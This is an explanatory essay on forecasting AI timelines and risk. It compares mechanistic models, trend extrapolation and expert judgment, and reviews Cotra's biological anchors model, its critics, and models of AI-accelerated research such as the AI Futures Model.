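# Mechanistic Models, Trend Extrapolation and Expert Judgment in Forecasting AI Risk

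## What AI forecasts predict and the three ways of making them

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a given ability, how fast it will improve after that, how soon people will use it widely, and how likely it is to do serious harm. Governments, AI companies and research funders use such estimates to decide what to prepare for and how soon. Published forecasts come mostly from surveys of AI researchers, prediction platforms such as Metaculus, and a few specialised groups. These groups include Epoch AI, which tracks the inputs to AI progress; METR, which tests what AI models can do; and the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI could speed up AI research.

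AI forecasters use three methods. A *mechanistic model*, also called a structural model, represents the causes of an outcome and computes the outcome from them. *Statistical extrapolation* fits a curve to past values of a quantity and extends the curve, without representing what drives the quantity. In *expert judgment*, people weigh the evidence in their heads and state a date or a probability, alone or as a group. Epidemiologists and climate scientists use the same three methods and have compared them for much longer than AI forecasters have.

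### What a forecast is about

Most AI forecasts predict when a capability will first exist in any system, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes later, when people have built the capability into widely used products and ways of working. Societal change follows, when the effects become measurable in productivity, employment or national security. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the policy research organisation RAND, and warn that the gaps can be long. American factories took decades to turn electric power into much higher productivity. Software spreads faster than electric motors, so the gaps may be shorter for AI, though nobody knows by how much. Some forecasters predict societal change directly by asking about *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the economy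 or society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

A computer scientist may expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most valuable work as well as people do) by 2030, while an economist expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. Sarma and colleagues observe that both may be right. The wording of a question can produce an even larger gap. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Both dates come from the same survey, so a difference in method cannot explain the 69-year gap. Definitions do not explain every dispute, because people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still disagree widely about dates and risks.

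Even two forecasts of capability can have different targets. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that benchmarks imply AI can manage with figures from OpenAI and Google on AI use inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that influential forecasts badly overestimate AI. But some of this gap exists because benchmarks and records of daily work measure different things. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the benchmark tasks are self-contained, a program can score them, and the human times come from people new to the problem. Naam's criticism does apply to anyone who treats a forecast date for benchmark tasks as a date for real research.

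Forecasting how fast AI will progress is different from forecasting when it will reach a milestone. Forecasters use *takeoff* to mean the period of rapid improvement that may follow the automation of AI research, and a takeoff that starts late can still be fast. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, put the median date for full automation of coding in mid-2032, yet gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of it. *Uplift* is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. It differs from the overall pace of AI progress, which also depends on computing power, and faster programming alone does not increase computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns the pace of research at one company and gives no date for a milestone.

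Forecasts of harm depend on all of this, and also on whether someone misuses the capability or the system itself behaves dangerously, and whether the safeguards fail. Suppose two forecasters agree about the technology, and both give a 50% chance that a dangerous capability exists by 2030. If one thinks such a capability would have a 2% chance of leading to disaster and the other thinks 20%, their probabilities of disaster by that route are 1% and 10%. A system with narrow skill in hacking or biology could also be dangerous well before AGI.

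### One date, forecast in three ways

The question of when AI will be able to do a software project that takes a skilled person a month shows how the methods differ. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) counted a month as 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because Richard Ngo had argued, in a 2023 essay on predicting AGI, that an AI which outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would also surpass humans at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. The other reason was that new employees take roughly a month to settle in and start being useful. Kwa and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out such a system transforming society or making catastrophic harm possible. They measure an AI's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes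 with a stated success rate, usually 50%.

**Statistical extrapolation.** Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and they extended that trend to estimate when it would reach 167 hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Extrapolating from only the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 gave a date of 2027.

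**Mechanistic model.** A modeller estimates how much computing power the leading companies will have each year, how quickly researchers will find better algorithms, and how much AI will speed up those researchers. The model then computes the year in which these are enough for AI to complete a month-long project. The AI Futures Project uses this method to forecast a related milestone called the *Automated Coder*, an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers.

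**Expert judgment.** The forecaster asks informed people for a date, or for the probability of success by a given year, and may take the median of their answers. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives such a forecast for a nearer point on the same scale. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40 hours.

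The *doubling time* is how long a growing quantity takes to double. The time left to reach a target is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings left, log₂(target ÷ present value). Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a time horizon of about five hours. Reaching 167 hours requires a 33-fold increase, or just over five doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would take about three years, until late 2028. This is somewhat earlier than the central date of Kwa and colleagues because the model was already above their trend line.

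Mechanistic models use a few more terms. Researchers measure the computation used to train an AI model in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, such as single multiplications. The totals are so large that researchers compare them by *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. Better algorithms achieve the same result with less computation, so modellers also use *effective compute*, which is training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, using algorithms ten times as efficient as those of the base year, the model's effective compute is 10²⁷ FLOP. A tenfold increase in training computation and a tenfold gain in efficiency together add two orders of magnitude to effective compute.

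A mechanistic model can represent a feedback loop that extrapolating a trend over time leaves out. More effective compute produces better AI, better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, and those algorithms raise effective compute again. The forecast depends largely on how strong this loop is and how soon a shortage of chips or experiments weakens it.

### How the methods mix

Few forecasts use only one method. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts of transformative AI and sorted them into quantitative models and judgment-based forecasts. It then divided the models into inside-view models, which are based on how the thing being forecast works, and outside-view models, which are based on how comparable cases have gone. Its preferred inside-view model was Cotra's biological anchors model, which estimates how much computation transformative AI would need by comparison with the brain. But Cotra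 used judgment to weight the different comparisons.

The AI Futures Project's model is just as mixed. It is built around METR's time-horizon trend, a fitted curve, but *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that data support only some of the model's parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. One such guess is the time horizon, at 80% success, that an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Daniel Kokotajlo cut it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6, a newer AI model, impressed him so much. His impression moved the forecast date, although the model's equations stayed the same.

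Forecasters use judgment again after running the model. In December 2025 Lifland's version of the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder milestone, and Lifland moved it to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. By August 2026 the group had three ways of setting the effective compute that the milestone requires, based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they each chose their own weights for combining the three.

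Extrapolation also requires judgment, because someone has to choose the quantity, the shape of the curve and the years to include. In April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated the current doubling time at four months, down from five and a half. Using four months instead of seven in the calculation above moves the forecast date for the month-long project from late 2028 to the summer of 2027.

Trends also inform expert judgment. Cotra began with the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and raised the figure to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. People's estimates can also be used in a model. The Direct Approach, an Epoch AI model, estimates when enough computation for transformative AI will be available, and its default inputs extend historical trends. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares some of those inputs with forecasters'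 own estimates of the same quantities. Anyone can replace the trends with these estimates, keep the equations, and get another date.

It is useful to ask which parts of a forecast come from data, which from a theory of causes and which from someone's opinion, because the name of the method seldom makes this clear.

### What a date or a probability claims

A forecaster's 80% intervals may contain the true value more or less than 80% of the time. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them occur. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and there are none yet for AGI. A good record on questions about the next month is some evidence of skill, but it does not show that the forecaster is calibrated about a machine unlike any that has existed.

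Published intervals can also omit important sources of uncertainty. The two-year interval of Kwa and colleagues reflects noise in the tasks, the test runs and the choice of models. It doesn't account for future changes in the trend or for benchmark results failing to carry over to real work. They say these account for most of their uncertainty, so they are far less confident than the interval alone would imply.

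Both omissions matter most when a forecast goes *out of range*, meaning it concerns conditions unlike any in the data used to fit the model. The month-long project is out of range because it takes 167 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, about a tenth of that. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure. Equal steps on the scale may also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

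Many published dates are *scenario projections*, which state what would happen if given assumptions held, rather than *forecasts*, which state what will happen. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI able to replace human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Turning this projection into a forecast requires estimating how likely a slowdown is. For example, if the chance of arrival is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 20%, the forecast is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also call for a pause or a much slower pace of development. If that happens and such AI does not arrive in 2027, their projection will not have been wrong, because its assumption did not hold.

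### Where forecasters part

Much of the disagreement between the camps is about whether past relationships will hold. Those who extend the time-horizon trend point to its regularity. METR found that an exponential curve fits the 2019–2025 data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and saw no sign of the slowing that an S-shaped curve would need. Modellers expect the trend to change, because growth in computing power may slow as companies run short of chips, energy or investors, while the automation of research may speed progress up. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon, so the curve must at some point rise faster than an exponential. But mechanistic models also rely on past relationships, such as the one between research effort and better algorithms, and those may also change.

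Forecasters also disagree about whether adding structure to a model adds information. If AI is already speeding up research, a forecast that ignores this leaves out something known. But if nobody has measured how strong the effect is, an equation for it contains a guess, and the precision of the output can hide that. Between April and December 2025, the AI Futures Project's median forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later, and the group attributed this more to better modelling than to new evidence. A supporter of such models would say that careful thought about causes corrected a large error, while a sceptic would say that a date that moved so far without much new data was never based on data. In August 2026, the group was somewhat encouraged that its three ways of setting the requirement gave similar dates. This agreement gives some support for the dates, but the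 three methods share the rest of the model, so an error there would affect them all.

The last dispute is about which mistakes are worst, and accuracy alone cannot settle it. An agency that writes safety rules for dangerous capabilities loses its time to prepare if the forecast date is too late, and loses money and perhaps some credibility if it is too early. An education ministry can often wait until changes in the labour market become visible, and rebuilding its courses around a technology that does not arrive may do more harm than waiting. The agency therefore has reason to use a model that includes an unproven feedback, even if it produces false alarms, while the ministry may reasonably prefer a simple trend extrapolation, which relies on fewer guesses.

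## Forecasting from computing power: the biological anchors model

The biological anchors model is the best-known mechanistic forecast of transformative AI. It compares the computation needed to train such a system with the computation that someone could afford in a given year, and it contains no feedback loop. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation and major funder of AI safety, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used the human brain and its evolution to estimate how much computation was necessary, and past trends to project how much would be affordable. Her median estimate for when the necessary computation would become affordable was 2052.

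### Why start from computation

Computation can be measured in FLOP, a unit that is the same in every laboratory, whereas the quality of data or ideas has no standard measure. Epoch AI adds that computation seems to be the main constraint on progress. Many network designs that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had more computing power. By Epoch AI's figures, computation had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, compared with a 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2012. Researchers had also found *scaling laws*, fitted curves that relate a network's performance to its size, data and training computation, and these looked regular enough to extrapolate.

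The approach also breaks the vague question of when AI will transform the economy into parts that people can check against historical records, such as chip prices, the largest training budgets and algorithmic efficiency. A reader who doubts one number can change it in Cotra's spreadsheet and see how much the forecast date changes. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, called the method, with caveats, the most informative forecast of transformative AI available in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*.

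Comparisons with the brain are much older than this model. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated from the retina to estimate that the whole brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. He expected strong AI around 2010, when supercomputers would reach that speed. They reached it in 2008, as *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) points out, but strong AI did not follow. In 2001, Ray Kurzweil estimated 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in 2023. Moravec and Kurzweil both estimated the computation needed to run a mind, and Cotra added the far larger amount needed to train one.

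### How much computation a transformative AI would need

Cotra first asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Three of her six answers use the brain as a guide to the network's size.

The brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times that, 10¹⁶. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, one analysis found that human-made devices use 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, but a useful AI would not need every skill that evolution selected for, so Cotra chose a smaller penalty by intuition. A neural network that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) if it had the same proportions as the networks of 2020. Scaling laws suggest that a network of that size needs about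 10¹³ training examples.

The training cost is the product of three terms:

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the FLOP the model performs per *subjective second*, the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in a second. P is the number of parameters, and KP^α is the number of training examples, where α is about 0.8. H is the *effective horizon length*, the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. H is about one second for predicting the next word, but might be years for learning to run a research project. Cotra called H the biggest source of uncertainty in the estimate. H is a property of training and differs from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a finished AI can complete.

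Multiplying the central values gives 10²⁹ FLOP for each second of the horizon length H, while Cotra's full distributions centre on about 10³⁰. Short horizons run from one second to 17 minutes, medium ones from 17 minutes to 12 days, and long ones from 12 days to 32 years. The geometric midpoint of the medium range is about nine hours, or 3 × 10⁴ seconds. At 10³⁰ FLOP per second of H, training would therefore take about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

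The *genome anchor* assumes the brain's processing speed but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸, with a horizon of one to 32 years. The *lifetime anchor* is the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because AI learns from so much more data than people do. GPT-3, a language model, had already been trained on the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of data. The *evolution anchor* is the computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra estimated this at 10⁴¹ FLOP by assuming 10²¹ creatures alive at a time, each with a nervous system about as powerful as a small worm's (10⁴ FLOP per second), over 10¹⁶ seconds.

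| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | above 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra set the weights by judgment and gives reasons for each. She treated the long-horizon network as the cautious default, and thought it 80% likely that the computation needed to train it, or less, would be enough. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because researchers would probably find ways to give a model useful feedback sooner. The lifetime anchor got little weight because, if it were right, a company could already have trained a transformative AI for between $30 million and $1 billion, and none had. For the same reason, Cotra ruled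 out every requirement below 10²³ FLOP, about what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. She also lowered the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

### From computation to a date

Cotra spent much less effort on the other half of the model. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She based the limit on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years until the total reduction reached a limit of between one and five orders of magnitude.

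These assumptions give a forecast for any year. Cotra's default settings begin in 2025 with 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. By 2040, spending has doubled seven and a half times, to about $180 billion, and each dollar buys 64 times as much compute, so the largest run is about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If better algorithms have halved the compute required every two and a half years since 2020, that run is equivalent to about 10³³ FLOP with 2020 methods. This meets the median requirements of the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, which together hold 35% of the weight, but is only about a thirtieth of the median for the medium-horizon network.

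Cotra repeated the calculation over the whole range of requirements and estimated the probability that someone would be able and willing to pay for the training run at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The AI could arrive later if data or reliability turned out to be the obstacle, or earlier if researchers found a cheaper route. Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancelled out and rounded the median to 2050. She regarded 2040 as the earliest plausible median and 2080 as the latest.

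In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036, mainly because she lowered the bar for what AI would need to do. In 2020 she had pictured an AI that could do nearly all remote work, including science. She now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, since that would soon lead to the rest. It also seemed possible to train AI to do this research with short horizons, which costs less. She allowed for research and investment to speed up as AI became more useful, and corrected her 2020 estimate of the price of computation, which had been nearly ten times too high.

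Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in May 2023, estimates the training computation that transformative AI requires by extrapolating neural scaling laws rather than using comparisons with the brain. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the default settings gave a median of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050, though these settings were not the considered view of Epoch AI's staff. Dropping the biological comparison avoids one line of criticism, but the date still depends on estimates of growth rates.

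### What the inputs got wrong

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in such models with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. He was updating Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. Davidson's model added the effect of AI on AI research, but most of the comparison also applies to Cotra's. Alexander used the comparison in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026.

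Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, but they did not account for companies training each model for longer. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year. Epoch AI measured about 200%, a tripling every year. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall.

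A constant-growth simplification shows how much this matters. Suppose that the gap in 2020 was 12 orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to a requirement of 10³⁵. The time needed to close it is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor:

- at 3.6 times a year, 12 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 22 years, so 2042;
- at 10.7 times a year, 12 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 12 years, so 2032.

Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because her growth rates fall over time. Her rates for the years after 2025 combine to a factor of only about 2.5 a year, and at that pace the same gap takes 30 years to close.

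The low figure for algorithms came mainly from a single study. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained leading image-recognition networks released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a famous network from 2012, on ImageNet, a standard set of pictures. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. But matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and researchers had already made most of the easy reductions in computation. Alexander cites later research in which algorithmic progress appeared to differ in speed by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. The most advanced models work on hard tasks, where much more improvement was still possible.

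Cotra then made the error larger by lengthening the halving time from 16 months to between two and three years. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but could not yet do so for training a transformative AI because nobody had trained one. A 16-month halving time is a gain of about 68% a year, while a tripling every year means a halving time of less than eight months. Using the study's figure unchanged would therefore have removed almost a third of the error, on a logarithmic scale, and the rest came from the choice of study. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other and that many readers would want to change it.

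The same study also supplied the 44-fold figure in the argument for concentrating on computation. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would grow about 2,000-fold in seven years. That is still far less than the growth in computation, but too much to treat as a minor correction.

When Crox reran Davidson's model with updated inputs, the date for full automation of the economy moved from about 2040 to about 2030. Alexander credits this to Epoch AI's growth rates and concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current views. Crox's breakdown supports a weaker conclusion, because about half of the correction came from replacing the estimate of how much computation is needed, which the biological anchors were meant to supply. The new growth rates alone moved the date only to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI models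 of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used this to cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. That change alone moved the date to 2032. With both changes, the model gave late 2028, and Crox's average over faster and slower scenarios was 2030.

### Whether the anchors carry any information

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, objected to the whole method in 2021, in an imaginary dialogue. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but he argued that nobody would predict AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. In his view they also use computation differently, and we overlook this only because we know so little about how either does it. He concluded that combining two unknowns cannot tell us the date ("an unknown key does not open an unknown lock"), and that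 doing so in six ways and averaging the results would not help.

Yudkowsky also argued that the model's errors were more likely to make its date too late than too early. Knowledge about how to build AI accumulates, so building it takes less and less computation, and a calculation that assumes today's methods will tend to give a date that is too late. Cotra had allowed for this with the halving time for algorithms, but Yudkowsky thought that number was uncertain enough to be chosen to give whatever date seemed reasonable. In 2020 the model put the date 30 years ahead, which fits Platt's law, an old joke among forecasters that strong AI is always 30 years away. Yudkowsky also tested the halving time against the past. If it were right, programmers with only the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the 2016 program that beat leading Go players, with 8 to 16 times its computation, which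 Yudkowsky found absurd.

Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions the report explicitly does not make. Cotra had asked when people could afford to build transformative AI by training one enormous network with 2020 methods, not predicted that they would build it that way. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky argued that the method sets a limit, because if even this wasteful route becomes affordable around the middle of the century, the real date is probably not much later. That is a fair defence of the logic, but a limit on how late AI might come is of little use to someone who needs to know how early it might come, and Cotra did publish probabilities for early dates.

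Events have supported Yudkowsky's view of which way the model erred and which parameter was responsible. Algorithms improved much faster than the model allowed, as the AlphaGo comparison had suggested. But Yudkowsky had emphasised a different mechanism. He expected that, if AGI was still decades away, researchers would replace deep learning with something better before it arrived. Instead, deep learning itself has advanced quickly with far more computation, as Cotra's approach assumed. Alexander points out that Yudkowsky argued that either deep learning would succeed soon or something better would replace it, and that the first seems to be happening.

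It is harder to judge whether the anchors themselves were informative. Alexander partly defends them by arguing that the extreme anchors cancel out, since keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. Critics answered in 2026 that this defends the average but not the method that produced it. A rough estimate with five factors, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, will typically be wrong by less than a factor of five, provided every factor is at least loosely based on reality. The critics took the evolution anchor, in which most of the computation is attributed to worms, as a sign that the method did not meet this condition, and they argued that the middle anchors are therefore suspect too.

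They also disputed Alexander's claim that nothing had yet undermined the model's basic picture. From 2024, companies got large gains by letting models compute for longer while answering, but Cotra's model counts only the computation used in training. Each earlier GPT generation had taken about a hundred times as much training computation as the last. GPT-5 probably took at most about ten times as much as GPT-4, yet progress sped up. Others replied that longer computation while answering can substitute for training only temporarily, because an AI that computes long enough on each task costs more than a person. Even so, a forecaster who tracked only training computation would have missed one of the main causes of progress after 2024.

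Alexander's retrospective also overstates what has been ruled out. It rejects the short-horizon anchor because AI can now do tasks that take people hours and still falls short of AGI, but this confuses METR's time horizon with Cotra's effective horizon. AI models that learned most of what they know by predicting the next word, with an effective horizon of about a second, now complete tasks that take people many hours. If anything, this is evidence that short-horizon training achieves more than Cotra expected in 2020. Effective compute also hasn't reached the short-horizon median. If it grew 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's level, it would be around 10³⁰ FLOP at the end of 2026, about a hundredth of that median.

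The same arithmetic explains why the choice of anchor matters less than it appears to. At 10.7 times a year, effective compute would pass the short-horizon median in about 2029, the long-horizon median in about 2034 and the evolution anchor in about 2038. An error of five orders of magnitude in the compute requirement would move the date by only five years, so the biological estimates have little effect on the forecast. This helps defend Cotra against the charge that one absurd anchor spoils the forecast, but the calculation assumes that growth continues at a pace that money and chips may not allow.

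### One or two numbers that decide the date

The blogger Nostalgebraist had made a similar complaint, arguing that the report, for all its elaborate structure, relied on one assumption, that Moore's law (the long decline in the price of computation) would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, any requirement eventually becomes affordable, even the computation needed to rerun evolution. Nostalgebraist added in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things.

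Alexander replies that a continuing fall in prices was only one of many background assumptions, and that working out its consequences was still useful. Nostalgebraist was right that one or two parameters would determine the answer, but the parameter that proved wrong was the one mentioned in the aside about image classifiers, not Moore's law.

Other work shows the same dependence. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* replaces Cotra's estimates in the model with those of superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-term questions. Their estimates for hardware prices, spending and algorithms differed from hers and substantially changed the resulting dates. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* finds that the doubling time for spending accounts for more of the difference than any other input that could be compared. At least one reader who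 reset every parameter in the spreadsheet got a median of around 2030.

Cotra's own revision is another example. In 2022 she moved her median ten years earlier, and a commenter on Astral Codex Ten noticed that none of her roughly five reasons was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. She left that rate uncorrected, and it later proved the most wrong of her numbers. A model with this much freedom can agree with the evidence, or with current opinion, for the wrong reasons. The same caution applies to the rerun that gave 2030, which, as Alexander remarks, matches the current mood. But the spreadsheet let critics find the weak number and say why they distrusted it, which is much harder to do with a date that someone states from intuition.

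### Fixed values and false confidence

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for the halving time of prices and for algorithmic efficiency, rather than probability distributions that change over time. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, also expected faster algorithmic progress.

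The criticism is fair for only part of the model. Cotra's distribution for the computation required spans more than ten orders of magnitude, so she is unlikely to have been overconfident there. But the model uses a single number for the computation available in each year, and errors in the growth rate compound. In the constant-growth example, if physical computation grows 2.8-fold a year, as the models implied, and algorithms improve by 30% a year, the 12 orders of magnitude take about 21 years. If algorithms instead triple in efficiency every year, they take 13. A forecaster unsure which rate was right would have spread the date over those eight years before considering any anchor, and would have given more probability to the early 2030s.

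Cotra tested other settings to get her range of plausible medians, which began in 2040. Measured growth rates move the median in Davidson's version of the model to 2034, and Crox's full update moves it to 2030, both well outside that range. Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis, with a distribution for every input, would have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial. But the distribution for algorithmic progress would have had to be wide enough to include a tripling every year, and the best study available in 2020 estimated growth of 68% a year.

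None of this shows that the 2052 forecast was wrong. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that would raise world economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%. AI able to do most intellectual work could exist for years before growth reached that level, if it ever did. Some forecasters who accept that AI has advanced much faster than the model's inputs implied still put their median date for such growth in the 2040s.

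## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

In the biological anchors model, algorithms improve at a rate that the modeller sets in advance. But that rate depends on research, and AI now does part of the research. The best argument for a mechanistic model is that it can include this effect. A curve fitted to the years before 2025 reflects what a growing number of people achieved with a growing supply of chips. Once AI takes over much of the research, progress has a different cause, and the old data provide almost no evidence of when the curve should bend or how far. A forecaster who models the research itself has some chance of predicting the bend, which extrapolation alone would miss until it had happened.

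Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. Any link may be weak. AI may do well on tests and still be little help to researchers, researchers may have to wait for computing power to run their experiments, and good ideas may become harder to find. Modellers estimate the strength of each link, and much of their disagreement is about those estimates.

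### Davidson's model and GATE

Tom Davidson's 2023 model starts from a training requirement estimated in the same way as Cotra's. It divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and ranks them by the effective compute an AI needs to do them. In each period, the best available AI does the tasks it can and people do the rest. The research input combines their labour with the computing power available for experiments. This input makes the technology more efficient, but each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the one before. The improvements raise effective compute, so AI can do more of the tasks in the next period.

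How abruptly progress speeds up depends on the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20% of the tasks and one that can do all of them. Suppose the gap is four orders of magnitude and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Crossing it takes four years without help from AI, and less if AI speeds up the research. If the gap is one order of magnitude, full automation follows within a year. Davidson's settings gave AGI in 2040, about ten years later than Crox's rerun with newer inputs.

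Epoch AI's GATE model extends the loop to the whole economy. AI that automates work raises economic output, part of that output pays for more chips and research, and these produce better AI. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034. The wider loop matters most for forecasts that run well past the automation of research, since chip factories and power stations take years to build. Modelling it also requires more numbers that nobody has measured, such as how much investors will spend on a technology that has not yet paid off.

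### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025. The model keeps the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but at first it used METR's time-horizon trend instead of the comparison with the brain.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The second concerns *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It ends with a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, an AI that matches the taste of the best human researcher and makes human researchers unnecessary. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers until it reaches superintelligence. The group defines this as an AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice their lead over the median professional.

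Coding and research taste are modelled separately because they face different limits. An AI that writes code faster lets a company set up experiments faster, but the experiments still need computing power, so each further gain in coding speed helps less. An AI with better research taste gets more out of each experiment, which is why the fastest simulated takeoffs usually come from improvements in taste.

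Whether taste alone can produce runaway progress depends on *b*, the time one doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. If *b* is below 1, each doubling is shorter than the last and their total length stays finite. With a first doubling of six months and *b* = 0.7, any number of doublings would fit within 6 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 20 months, though a physical limit would eventually stop them. If *b* is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress slows unless the company adds computing power. With Lifland's median settings *b* is about 1.2, so taste alone is not enough. But *b* is below 1 in 38% of the simulations and below 0.7 in 17%, so even a forecaster who accepts all the model's equations can't tell whether the third stage will last months or many years.

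### Kwa's model with eight parameters

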